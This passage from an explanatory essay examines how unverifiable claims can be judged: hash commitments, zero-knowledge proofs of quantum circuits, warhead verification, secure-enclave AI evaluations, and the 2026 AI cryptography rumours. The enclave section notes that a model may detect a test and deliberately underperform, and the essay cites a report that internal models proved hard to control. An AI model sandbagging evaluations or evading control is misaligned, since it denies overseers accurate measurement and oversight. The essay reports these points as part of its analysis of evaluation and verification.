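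With the toy, a researcher could publish 25 and decide later which word it stood for, because ROSE also adds up to 125. Real hash functions prevent this. SHA-256, a common one, has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody has found two documents with the same one. Even a tiny change in the text gives an unrelated fingerprint. The one for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the one for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

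A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. If a researcher hashes the name of one of 1,000 well-known programs, a computer can hash all 1,000 names and find the match at once. The researcher can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, then revealing the string together with the text.

On 30 November 2026, for example, the applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had obtained unpublished codebreaking research by Anthropic and publicly shared a hash of the paper's title. According to The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026), the security researcher Michael Debono then posted a possible title, a highly technical phrase about quantum algorithms and lattices. The Block computed its hash and got the same value as Kobeissi. Debono is very unlikely to have guessed such a phrase, so he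 had probably seen the title or heard it from someone. The match is very strong evidence that the two men had the same title, but it doesn't show that the paper's result is correct.

The fingerprints that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview were also hashes, made from documents about unrepaired flaws. A hash contains no date, but many people saw and copied these in April, so any document that matches one must have existed by then. Until Anthropic releases the matching document, the hash is almost no evidence of a flaw, because a hash of any other text would look just as convincing. Even after the flaw is repaired, outsiders can't check the hash without the document's exact text.

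A matching document proves only that Anthropic had written that text before it published the hash. Someone has to run the attack on the old version of the software to find out whether the flaw was real. The hash also can't show whether a model or a person found the flaw. And a claimant can publish hashes of 100 guesses and later open only the one that turned out to be right, so observers should count the unopened hashes too.

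Hashes can also help test AI models. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Bricman proposed "hashmarks", sets of test questions on sensitive subjects such as biological weapons, published with hashes of the answers instead of the answers. A developer hashes its model's answer and compares the result with the published hash. This lets anyone score a model without the test revealing the answers to people who don't already know them.

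The answers have to be short and standardised, because a correct answer in different words gives a different hash. But short answers are easier to guess. If a question has a million plausible answers and each hash takes a thousandth of a second, an attacker can try them all in 17 minutes. A deliberately slow hash that takes one second would stretch this to nearly 12 days on one processor. A capable model could defeat this precaution by narrowing the million candidates to a few hundred, which its user could then check against the published hash. And if the hashed answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one will be marked wrong.

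### Google's secret circuit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know what they are. The method works only if Ann can't predict Ben's choices.

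At the end of March 2026, Google used a much more elaborate version to support a claim about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of web traffic. A user's public key is a point on a curve, computed by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. That number is the private key. Ordinary computers can't work back from the point to the number in any practical time. A large enough quantum computer could do so using Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one.

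Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that such a computer could be much smaller than people had thought. They designed two circuits for the attack, each a sequence of operations on qubits, the units of a quantum computer's memory. One needed at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needed up to 1,450 qubits but only 70 million gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key, if it had done the first half of the work in advance.

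Google had published its earlier circuits of this kind in full, but it withheld the new ones and released a zero-knowledge proof instead. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) argued that the full design would show attackers how to proceed, and that an unsupported estimate could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. The owners of these systems needed to know how much time they had, because replacing the cryptography will take years.

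The proof covered only the most computationally intensive part of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on the curve. Google wrote a program that takes such a circuit as secret input, publishes its hash, tests it on 9,024 pairs of points and counts its qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can run these tests because Google used a restricted type of circuit. Special software then produced a short proof that the program had run to the end without finding an error. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

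For the version with fewer qubits, the program confirmed that each addition uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The full attack uses 28 additions, each with table lookups that require about 197,000 more gates. The total is 28 × 2,897,000, or about 81 million gates, which is below the announced 90 million. The same calculation for the other version gives about 64 million.

These calculations use published methods, but the proof doesn't cover them. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, from Symbolic Software, the company Kobeissi founded, points out that the proof would not catch a mistake elsewhere in the attack. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits also assumes that engineers can keep error rates in a huge machine as low as they are in today's small ones. Symbolic Software called the result a strong signal but not conclusive evidence. It still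 advised clients to design new systems that resist quantum computers, because permanently exposing secrets by preparing too late is worse than wasting money by preparing too early.

### What 9,024 tests can show

Google did not need a perfect circuit, since Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions are wrong. It wanted to show that the circuit was right on at least 99% of inputs. If a circuit is wrong on a fraction e of them, the probability that it passes every test is

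(1 − e)⁹⁰²⁴

A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 1 in 2¹³⁰ chance of passing, which is effectively zero. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 1 in 8,000, and at 0.01% it is about 41%.

The odds of 1 in 8,000 apply to a single attempt, and a claimant can try more than once. Google's program, rather than a person in Ben's role, computed the tests from the circuit itself, so Google could not choose easy tests and then keep them. But anyone who changes the circuit gets new tests. Flipping a bit twice, for instance, leaves what the circuit does unchanged but changes its hash, and therefore the tests. Someone with a circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs can make thousands of such harmless changes, test each version in private, and produce a proof only for one that passes.

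This happened in an open competition that grew out of Google's paper, where contestants had to pass the same kind of test (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026, *ECDSA.Fail*). The rules gave each circuit a 48-bit tag that changed only its tests, so a contestant could try up to 2⁴⁸ versions of the same circuit, enough to hide an error rate of almost 0.4%. Hiding a 1% error rate would take about 2¹³⁰ attempts, so Google's 99% bound holds even if someone retries.

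The remedy is to choose new tests after the circuit is fixed. Long and colleagues ran an adapted version of one winning circuit on 100,000 random inputs, and it was right 99.81% of the time. A circuit with that error rate would pass the original 9,024 tests about once in 31 million attempts, which is unlikely by luck but achievable by searching. In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) then repaired a later circuit and found no failures on another 100,000 inputs. That suggests an error rate below about 0.003%, although they could still construct inputs that broke the circuit's assumptions.

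Whether 99% accuracy per addition is good enough depends on how errors build up over the 28 additions. If errors were independent and any one of them ruined the attack, it would succeed about 75% of the time. An attacker could tolerate that success rate, because they can easily check a recovered private key against the public key and can repeat a failed run.

### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that supposedly showed a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original checking program accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the proof relied on faults in that program, not on a quantum breakthrough. The faults made the program miscount the gates and accept operations that no quantum computer can perform.

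An expert would have rejected a claim of zero gates. But a dishonest claimant would have chosen a believable figure, such as 1.9 million, and outsiders could not have told that forgery from a real advance by looking at the proof. Google repaired the program. Trail of Bits said that Google's scientific claims were unaffected, since the existence of faults that allow forgery doesn't show that anyone had already exploited them.

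The figure of 1 in 2¹³⁰ was only the chance that a bad circuit would pass on its test inputs by luck. The chance of a serious mistake in a new and complicated program is far higher, perhaps one in 20 or one in 100, and an observer's doubt should never have fallen below that. Trail of Bits argues that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in software instead of scientific experts. Outsiders could at least inspect this software, because Google had published the program and good instructions for using it, which is how Trail of Bits found the faults.

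The proof can also be trusted only until a large enough quantum computer exists, because its own security depends on elliptic curves. Babbush and colleagues note that such a computer could forge it.

### What secrecy gained

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria independently confirmed Google's claim by publishing complete designs in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). They needed close to the same number of qubits as Google's and about a tenth fewer gates. His paper came out 63 days after Google's (Ivezic, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, 2026). By late July, more than 100 people in the ECDSA.Fail competition, working with AI agents, had improved the designs further.

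| Point-addition circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, best score (July) | 1,151 | 1.3 million | Yes |
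| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

The competition scored circuits by multiplying qubits by gates, and its best July entry had half the score of Google's better circuit. But the competition set a slightly easier task, in which one of the two points is known in advance. The adapted version, which drops that assumption, scores about a third below Google's. Long and colleagues caution that even this comparison is inexact because the teams counted resources differently.

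Anyone who dismissed Google's claim because of the forged proof would have been wrong. The open designs are better evidence than the proof was, because experts can read them, test them on new inputs and look for mistakes.

Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, gave his account in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), on the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared. He had found the improvement a year earlier and meant to publish it, as he had with similar work. This time he met objections that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography before quantum computers arrived, in which case the details could help attackers more than defenders. He describes the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise, which he accepted partly because he had always wanted to publish such a proof.

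Gidney did not expect the secret to last the year. Multiplication uses the most resources of any step in adding two points, and four months before the announcement his team had published a more efficient way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and combined the ideas. Gidney thinks the secret would have leaked anyway. After the announcement, many more people entered a small field, knowing that a solution existed. Any government or criminal could also learn from it whom to pressure. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

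Keeping the design secret for two months achieved very little, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits during that time. Withholding it would have protected people only if the secrecy had lasted until such machines existed or until most systems had changed their cryptography. The proof was more useful. If the real alternative was to say nothing, it gave defenders a credible estimate two months earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

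The same method might work better for an ordinary software flaw. A company can often repair one within weeks, in which case two months of secrecy would cover the whole period of danger. Trail of Bits notes that the industry normally allows 30 days between a repair and the publication of details. It argues that a proof can't replace that publication, because defenders learn from the details too.

### Comparing warheads without looking inside

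Disarmament inspectors have a similar problem with physical objects. They need to confirm that the object a state is about to dismantle is a real nuclear warhead, but the state won't let them see the design. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm this without seeing the design.

The inspectors first need a warhead they believe is real, for instance one picked at random from missiles on duty. To compare it with the object due to be dismantled, they send a beam of neutrons through each, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. These counts would form a picture of the design, so the state secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring a real warhead's total to a fixed value.

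Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. The state preloads that detector with 700 counts. A matching object brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank picture. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through brings that detector to 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, its square root, so a difference of 100 stands out. The preloaded counts vary randomly in the same way, so the scatter doesn't reveal the 300 either.

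The state might try to load the detectors to suit a fake, so it has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other object. A set that suits the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the real warhead and producing the wrong total. A cheating state would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten rounds undetected. The inspectors' choice serves the same purpose as Ben's in the game with the balls.

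In 2016 a team at Princeton tried the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium blocks. Its detectors used droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, instead of electronics that someone could secretly tamper with. The team could tell matching arrangements from different ones without recording their layout. Scott Kemp, one of the two researchers who later modelled the Burevestnik, belonged to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that proposed a related method. It distinguishes isotopes, so it could expose a fake that replaced weapons-grade uranium with a cheaper kind of the same shape. Researchers there tested it in 2018 on stand-in objects.

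These experiments show that the physics works on simple objects, but a treaty would also need equipment that both sides trust and measurements that work on complete warheads. The method proves only that two objects match. If the reference was a dummy, every identical dummy will pass, so the inspectors' confidence depends on how they chose the reference.

### Secure hardware for testing AI

An AI developer could in principle give a zero-knowledge proof of a test score, but the computation is slow. A system called zkLLM, presented in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that speed, a test with 1,000 questions would take about ten days.

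Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose contents are encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The chip then signs an attestation, which includes a hash of the program it ran. A developer could load a secret model into the enclave, and a tester could load secret questions. Both would inspect the test program beforehand and agree that it may release only the score, so the developer would never see the questions and the tester could not copy the model.

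Early trials have used harmless material. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, worked with AISI and Anthropic on a demonstration that used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in place of a secret model and public biology questions in place of sensitive ones. In 2025 researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard tests on a version of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 and produced an attested result. These trials show that the steps can work together, but not how well the method would work for a leading model that runs on many chips at once, or for a test in which the model uses tools over several days.

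The protection also depends on who has the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Anyone with those keys can sign a false attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, and the developer often owns the server, so this is a serious weakness here. The two sides could use a machine in a neutral building, but they would then have to trust its guards.

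If the hardware works perfectly and a model scores 20% on a test of dangerous biology, the attestation proves that a model with a certain hash gave those answers under the test program. The developer could still have supplied a weaker version than the one it uses, so testers need to compare the hashes of the two. The model may also have detected the test and performed below its ability, or it might have scored 60% with better tools. A tester who suspects this has to change the prompts and try again, and each change needs the developer's consent if the enclave accepts only programs that both sides have approved.

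## Leaks, official confirmation and conduct as evidence

Outsiders often get neither access nor a proof from claimants. They then have to judge the claims from leaked documents, statements by officials who have seen the evidence, and the behavior of well-informed people.

### Leaked documents

Readers find a leaked document persuasive because they assume it wasn't written for them. An engineer might get away with a lie in a press release, but colleagues would notice the same lie in an internal memo. This reasoning fails if the document is a forgery, if its author didn't know the facts, or if the claimant wanted it leaked.

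On 9 November 2015, President Putin met military commanders in Sochi. Russian television showed a page, filmed over a general's shoulder, about a planned nuclear-powered torpedo called Status-6. According to the page, the torpedo would travel up to 10,000 km at a depth of about 1,000 m and contaminate an enemy's coast so badly that nobody could use it for a long time. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the cameras had caught secret material and the Kremlin would prevent this from happening again.

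The page was unlikely to be a forgery, since it appeared at the president's meeting and Peskov treated it as genuine. The developer it named, the Rubin design bureau, designs Russian submarines and would have known the plans. It is harder to believe that the page was shown by accident, because channels under the Kremlin's influence aired the shot, the government's newspaper then published details of the weapon, and Putin had used the meeting to promise weapons that could get past any missile defence.

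A staged leak deserves about as much credit as a press release. Its contents may still be true, because a government with a real torpedo project had as much reason to show the page as a government without one. The Pentagon listed such a torpedo among Russia's projects in early 2018, and Putin presented it publicly that March. It was later named Poseidon, and in 2022 the Russian navy received the *Belgorod*, a submarine adapted to carry it. On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that a Poseidon had been launched from a submarine the day before and had run on its reactor for the first time. He gave no distance or speed, and an underwater run is even harder for outsiders to follow than the Burevestnik's flight.

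The page was therefore right about the project, but almost ten years passed before Russia even claimed a nuclear-powered run. It was a mistake to think the page described a weapon that already worked in 2015, or to dismiss it as purely for show.

Anthropic's Mythos model also became public through a leak. On 26 March 2026 Fortune reported that the company had left unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The files included a draft blog post that called Claude Mythos the most powerful model Anthropic had built and said it was far ahead of all other models in cyber capabilities. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model and blamed the leak on human error in setting up its publishing software.

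The release was probably an accident, since within days Anthropic also accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, which did not help its business. But the draft lacked the usual advantage of leaked documents, because Anthropic had written it as publicity and the error only released it early. Anthropic certainly knew the model, so the remaining doubt was whether it had exaggerated. Twelve days after the draft leaked, Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview, and outside tests soon provided much better evidence than the draft.

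### What employees say

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

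Outsiders can't test this claim, and they don't know which employees ran the tests and which heard about them from colleagues. If ten employees got their information from the same internal report, they count as one source. Employees who want their company to slow down have a reason to stress the danger, though people who fear a model after working with it would say the same things. Neither company's published reply denied that such models exist. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

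The report claims both that the internal models are much stronger and that they are hard to control. The first claim soon gained support, because both companies credited unreleased models with new discoveries in cryptography. Those discoveries are not evidence for the second claim, since a fully controllable model could have made them.

### The rumours of November 2026

On 15 November an Anthropic employee sent a 283-page draft to about 20 cryptographers who were soon to meet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*. The employee asked them to share it only with close collaborators. The draft described an attack on lattice cryptography, which protects data using mathematical problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography is the basis of two American standards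 for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

The attack posed no practical danger. CNN reported that it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Anthropic explained in its own summary, which thezvi reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that its method beats earlier ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. But few of the many people who had heard of the paper had read it.

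Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a blog comment on 24 November, which he later struck out, that he had heard many rumours of a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that on 25 November he wrote that he was virtually certain, from several sources he trusted, that the AI companies had results that would break some of the cryptography now in use. He added that he didn't know what the results were, that the story might have become distorted as people passed it on, and that what he was sure of fell far short of fast factoring. Two days later he said he had specific information about a theoretical result that would appear soon and endanger nothing, and he distinguished this from the more alarming rumours.

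Aaronson reported second-hand testimony as it ought to be reported, giving a separate degree of confidence for each claim and saying where his knowledge stopped. Most people who repeated his claims left out these qualifications. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* describes what happened next. On 28 November an app developer, Franz Bruckhoff, posted a rumour that an AI company had cracked RSA with the commonly used 2,048-bit keys. Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people". He didn't name them, and their accounts add little evidence unless at least one of them had a source outside the chain that began with Aaronson and the MIT draft.

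People also read meaning into small details. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that a workshop organiser renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which set off more speculation. An Anthropic engineer posted a link to the bare website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which the workshop's participants had just formed. Such details would look the same whether the secret paper broke RSA or, as it turned out, had nothing to do with RSA.

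The companies' silence was also hard to interpret. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that it had made the affair "a clown show". A quick denial about RSA would have spared many security teams a lost weekend. It would also have set a precedent, because if a company denies every false rumour, people will take its silence about another as confirmation. A few days later, OpenAI did deny a rumour, spread by the investor Martin Shkreli, of a proof that ordinary computers can do everything quantum computers can.

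Anthropic published the lattice results on 30 November, and the panic subsided. The Straits Times reported that the feared breach appeared not to have happened, "at least for now". The qualification was wise, because the paper disproved the rumour about its contents but was no evidence about what else the companies might have found.

### The official warnings

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect some current cryptography. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, also told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

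The agencies didn't identify the discoveries. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* reasonably warned against treating the notice as proof of the weekend's rumour, since it might have referred to the lattice papers. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the American notice referred to these findings and that the lattice papers were unrelated. The weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards.

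The companies did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not publish a zero-knowledge proof like the one Google had used for its quantum circuit.

Between the two announcements, Britain confirmed the finding. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters on 3 December that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He gave no details either.

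The discovery is real, but Whitehouse's word "valid" would be correct whether or not the weakness was useful to a thief. Suppose the best known attack on some cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion billion steps a second, a method a million times faster would still take about 10 million years, while one 2⁶⁰ times faster would take about five minutes.

The difference also affects what the companies could have shown. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) makes this point about two attacks that Anthropic published in July. One weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anyone could test it by running the code against a smaller version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The other improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, and was much harder to check. A computer can verify a formal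 proof of such a speed-up, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it does.

The lack of a demonstration is very weak evidence against the companies' claim, because a calculation that is impossible in practice may remain so even after a weakness speeds it up. It would be strong evidence against a company that said it could quickly break a cipher in everyday use, as the missing factors were against the 2023 claim about RSA.

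### Who confirmed what

Two companies, two governments and several newspapers reported the discovery, but they aren't seven or eight separate pieces of evidence.

The companies are rivals, and each says it found its weaknesses without the other. If so, an elementary mistake is less likely, because both groups would have had to make one. But they haven't said whether they found the same weakness. Without dates, outsiders also can't rule out that one company started looking after hearing that the other had succeeded. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, as Gidney observed about Google's circuit.

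The companies also wrote that they had consulted the American government closely on what to disclose and when, so their joint statement is not independent of it. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the NSA wanted such research confined to small teams that coordinate with the agency. The two announcements should therefore count as one agreed account wherever they use the same reassuring phrases.

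The British agency depends on the Americans in a different way. It belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, which has worked closely with the NSA for decades. The agency didn't find the weakness separately, and The Record reported that the United States had briefed it on the discovery. But in mathematics, where a result came from matters less than whether someone competent has checked it. A referee who reads a proof line by line provides a real check, even though the author supplied the proof.

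Suppose an outsider thinks the finding is as likely to be sound as mistaken, and that the NSA is 20 times as likely to vouch for a sound result as for a mistaken one. The NSA's notice then raises the probability that the finding is sound to about 95%. That rises to 99.8% if British mathematicians worked through the argument themselves and are equally reliable, but stays at 95% if they only accepted an American summary. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that they worked through it, but he didn't describe any checking.

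The agencies' interests matter too. The NSA had wanted organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography for years, so a frightening announcement served its policy. But the NSA also reads foreign messages, so it gains from weaknesses that nobody else knows about, and a public warning gives up some of that advantage. Britain's NCSC had less to gain from exaggeration, because it told organisations that its existing timetable was good enough.

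Anthropic's new claims also deserve more initial trust because its earlier ones survived hostile readers and its newer models are stronger. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the HAWK and AES attacks. Ivezic reports that HAWK's designers, who had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, withdrew their scheme the day after publication.

Governments would want to calm people whether or not an attack was close, so the official assurance of "no immediate threat" is weaker evidence than the admission that a weakness exists. How the same governments and companies behaved is a better guide than that assurance.

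### What people who knew did

In their statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and critical systems sooner. Such a move takes a lot of engineering time, so it might seem to be a signal that is hard to fake.

The companies would have had to pay most of that cost anyway. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reported in October that new commercial equipment for America's national security systems must support post-quantum methods from 2027, and that older systems that can't run them will be phased out by 2030. In April Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had brought its own target forward to 2029. It cited Google's circuit and an estimate by Oratomic,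 a quantum computing company, that as few as 10,000 qubits of another type could break a common elliptic curve. Neither was related to the December findings. An older reason to hurry is that spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have the means.

Only the companies' haste can therefore be evidence of secret knowledge, and its strength depends on how likely a company without that knowledge would be to rush. Suppose a company that knows of a serious weakness has a 90% chance of rushing, and one that knows nothing but has just read the NSA's notice has a 45% chance. Haste then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a 50% probability that the company knows of a weakness to 67%. In October, before any warning, a company that knew nothing might have had only a 5% chance of rushing, so haste then would have had a ratio of 18 and raised the probability to about 95%.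 The companies haven't said when they changed their plans.

The new date is also only a promise so far. By July 2027 outsiders will be able to check part of it by connecting to the companies' public servers and seeing which methods the servers accept, but they won't be able to see the internal systems that hold the models.

The NSA's reported request to restrict the research is more informative. According to Heise, it came before the rumours spread, so it can't have been a reaction to public alarm. An agency has little reason to interfere with two leading companies over an unimportant result. However, this evidence is weakened by its reliance on unnamed sources. The latest account, AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), published on 6 December, cites a New York Times report of a request to suspend the work altogether. The NSA did not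 immediately reply to AFP's questions.

AFP took the joint statement to mean that the companies were continuing the research. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. Both points defend the research, but neither shows whether any of it has paused.

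The governments also didn't act as though codes were about to be broken. The NCSC kept its deadline of 1 January 2031 for the most urgent changes, and CNA reports that it kept 2035 for the rest. Whitehouse said people need not worry about their bank accounts. Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that the NSA's guidance, published with its warning, allowed RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet. Allowing that would be reckless if a fast way to factor large numbers existed. These choices support the reassurance better than its wording does, because a mistake would put the officials' own networks at risk.

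### Guessing the algorithm

Because nobody would name the weak algorithms, cryptographers looked for them in the NSA's guidance. Several, including Alfred Menezes of the University of Waterloo, pointed to P-256, an elliptic curve that websites use to prove their identity. On 4 December Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, announced plans to move away from it, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

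Google's step places a heavy burden on other people. Google explains in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys that belong to certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. Visitors to a site that still relies on such a key will see a full-page warning. A little over half of the certificates issued in November contained P-256 keys, but most of those keys belong to the websites themselves, and Google only encourages sites to replace them.

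This is weaker evidence than it looks. Mozilla said it had no inside information, so its decision adds nothing to the NSA notice that prompted it. Google hasn't said whether it had any. The NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, and a cautious company following the agency's list would have removed the same curve. Google also prefers replacement certificates that meet an older NSA standard, which permits a larger elliptic curve, so it evidently doesn't regard all elliptic curves as broken.

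It is reasonable to suspect a weakness in P-256, but the evidence supports no more than suspicion. Kobeissi, who runs the consultancy Symbolic Software, told CNA that nothing in the browser makers' behaviour indicated they believed in "a practical break of P-256 today". If Google knew of a working attack, it would be odd to leave the keys trusted for another three months.

### The fall in Bitcoin

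Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit, a financial news site. The same article cited the Financial Times' report that the companies' findings don't break RSA-2048. That report contradicts the rumour Musk had amplified, but the security of RSA doesn't protect Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves instead. Bitcoin's curve has the same key length as P-256 but a different equation, and a weakness in one might or might not carry over to the other.

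A price can reveal secret knowledge if somebody who has it trades before the news comes out. But this fall came amid public warnings and rumours, when even traders who knew nothing about the mathematics had good reason to sell if they expected others to panic. The fall is therefore evidence of fear and hardly any evidence about the codes.

The confusion itself did harm. Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, complained that security staff had lost two nights' sleep and spent money on consultants over the lattice paper. James Lyne, who heads the cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute, told CNN that the companies should have rebutted the wilder claims sooner. He had no such complaint about the disclosure to the government, and thought two separate stories had merged. People who had just seen the first story prove harmless had to take the second seriously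 two days later.

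## How a display can deter when nobody can check it

Deterrence means stopping an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. An opponent can expect this even if it thinks the claim behind the threat is probably false. A state facing a threat it cannot verify is in a similar position to the security staff who read the cryptography warnings of December 2026 and had to act before anyone would tell them which algorithm was weak.

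Suppose a state wants to seize an island from a neighbour that says it has a new missile. If the missile doesn't exist, the seizure is worth G to the attacker. If it does exist, the neighbour fires it and the attacker ends up losing L. Staying at home brings neither gain nor loss. If the attacker thinks the missile is real with probability p, the average value of attacking is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

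This falls below zero when p is greater than G ÷ (G + L), so the attacker should then hold back. With G = 10 and L = 190, the threshold is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. An attacker who is 94% sure that the neighbour is bluffing should still hold back. The general who moved air defences on a 10% chance of a real missile reasoned the same way.

A more frightening claim lowers the threshold. If the neighbour claims a weapon that would leave the attacker with a loss of 390 instead of 190, the threshold drops to 2.5%. The bigger claim deters better unless the attacker finds it less than half as believable. This gives claimants a reason to exaggerate.

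### How many claimants can bluff

Imagine 1,000 states in the neighbour's position. Only 20 of them (2%) really have the missile, and all 20 show it off. If a share b of the other 980 stage a bluff, an attacker who sees a display should believe it with probability

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × b)

This equals 5% when 0.98 × b = 0.38, so b is about 39%. At that point, 380 bluffers and 20 capable states produce 400 displays, of which 5% are genuine. Every bluff works until the number of bluffers passes 380.

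The 600 states that stay quiet are worse off, because the attacker can tell that they have no missile. If bluffing has no downside, they will bluff too. All 1,000 states then make a display, so seeing one leaves the attacker's belief that a state has a missile at 2%, below the threshold. The attacker therefore ignores every display, and cheap talk fails even for the 20 states that are telling the truth.

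A real attacker has to guess both the 2% and the share of bluffers, with few past cases to go by. If it assumes that 60% of weak states bluff when only 20% do, it will put the chance that a display is genuine at 3% when it is really 9%. It will then attack a state it should have left alone.

When bluffing costs more, either fewer weak states bluff or displays deter more attacks. Suppose an attack would cost a weak state 100 and a convincing bluff costs it 10. Bluffing is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than 10 percentage points. If fewer than 39% of weak states bluffed, attackers would leave every displaying state alone, and more states would start bluffing. If more than 39% did, attackers would ignore displays, and bluffing would waste money. So 39% of weak states end up bluffing, and attackers hold back from 10% of the states that display. If a bluff costs 60,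 they hold back from 60%. If it costs more than 100, no weak state bluffs and attackers can believe every display.

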